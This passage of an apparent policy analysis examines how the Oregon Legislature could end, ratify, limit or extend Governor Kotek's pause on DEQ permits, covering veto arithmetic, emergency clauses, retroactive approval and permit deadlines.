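A bill to end the pause would need at least 10 House Democrats and five Senate Democrats, even if every Republican voted for it. Kotek would presumably veto it. To override the veto if every member were present, Republicans would need 19 Democrats in the House and nine in the Senate, almost half of the Democrats in each chamber.

The bill would also need an emergency clause, because without one the repeal would take effect in September, after the pause had ended. Since 1921, Oregon governors have been able to veto an emergency clause without vetoing the rest of the bill, as the state Supreme Court explained in *Lipscomb v. State Bd. of Higher Ed* (Linde, 1988). Kotek could therefore sign the repeal but veto its emergency clause, which would keep the pause in place until July 1.

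Legislators can avoid a veto by sending a bill to the voters, but that would help only if they held a special election before July. Negotiating with Kotek is more realistic. She could lift the pause with another letter at any time during the session, and she needs legislators to pass her own bill. A few Senate Democrats could demand an earlier end date or an exemption for eastern Oregon in return for their votes.

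### What each outcome would do to the question of authority

A law ratifying the pause would help the state most. The Legislature can tell DEQ to stop issuing a class of permits, so once such a law took effect, the pause would no longer depend on whether the governor could order it by letter or whether DEQ should have adopted a rule. But if the law took effect in late March, more than five months of the pause would already have passed.

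Legislators could try to cover those months by approving the halt retroactively to October 9. Legislatures can often approve afterward what they could have authorized in advance, though courts are more cautious when this takes away rights that people already have. A company with an undecided application has a weaker claim to such a right than one with a permit. A law that applied only from its effective date would leave the halt's legality in the earlier months unsettled, although the Umatilla case might become moot anyway. The state could cite the law as approval of what Kotek did, while the city and county could cite it as evidence that she had needed legislation all along.

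New permit conditions would not settle whether Kotek had the authority to pause permits. If legislators required batteries instead of diesel generators but did not mention the pause, Kotek could say that lawmakers had acted and let DEQ resume permitting. The Environmental Quality Commission might need months to write rules for the new conditions, and DEQ would be under pressure to hold applications in the meantime. Legislators could avoid repeating the dispute by saying in the bill whether DEQ may wait for those rules, and whether applications filed before the law took effect must meet the new conditions.

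If legislators wanted to prevent similar orders, they could require a statute or a formal commission rule to halt a whole class of permits. They could also give DEQ a deadline for deciding air and wastewater permits. The deadline might be more useful to applicants, because a judge could enforce it without ruling on the governor's powers. Kotek would have little reason to sign either measure as a separate bill. She would find it harder to refuse if legislators put it in a reform bill she wanted, because under *Lipscomb* a governor can strike only the emergency clause from a bill that isn't a spending bill. Even then, the law might not settle whether the existing pause was legal. The state could argue that legislators would not have banned such orders unless they had been legal before, and opponents could answer that the law only confirmed an existing limit.

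If no bill passes, the letter expires and DEQ can resume deciding permits on July 1. Kotek could let that happen. She called the halt a "time limited pause" in her letter, which OPB quoted.

An extension would be harder to defend, because neither of the reasons the governor gave in October would still apply. She would need a new one, such as a study of the combined pollution from generators or a rule that the commission was already writing. Waiting for the 2028 session would be the most obvious reason, but a weak one. That session can run from February 1 to March 6, so a pause lasting until its final day would total 514 days, nearly twice the original 265. It would also exceed the one year federal law allows for deciding a major source's construction permit.

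The Legislature's failure to act would not settle much in court. Kotek could point out that legislators had a full session to overrule her and did not, while opponents could reply that legislators did not adopt a moratorium either. An extension would therefore depend on the same statutes as the original letter, and Kotek would have to justify a longer delay.
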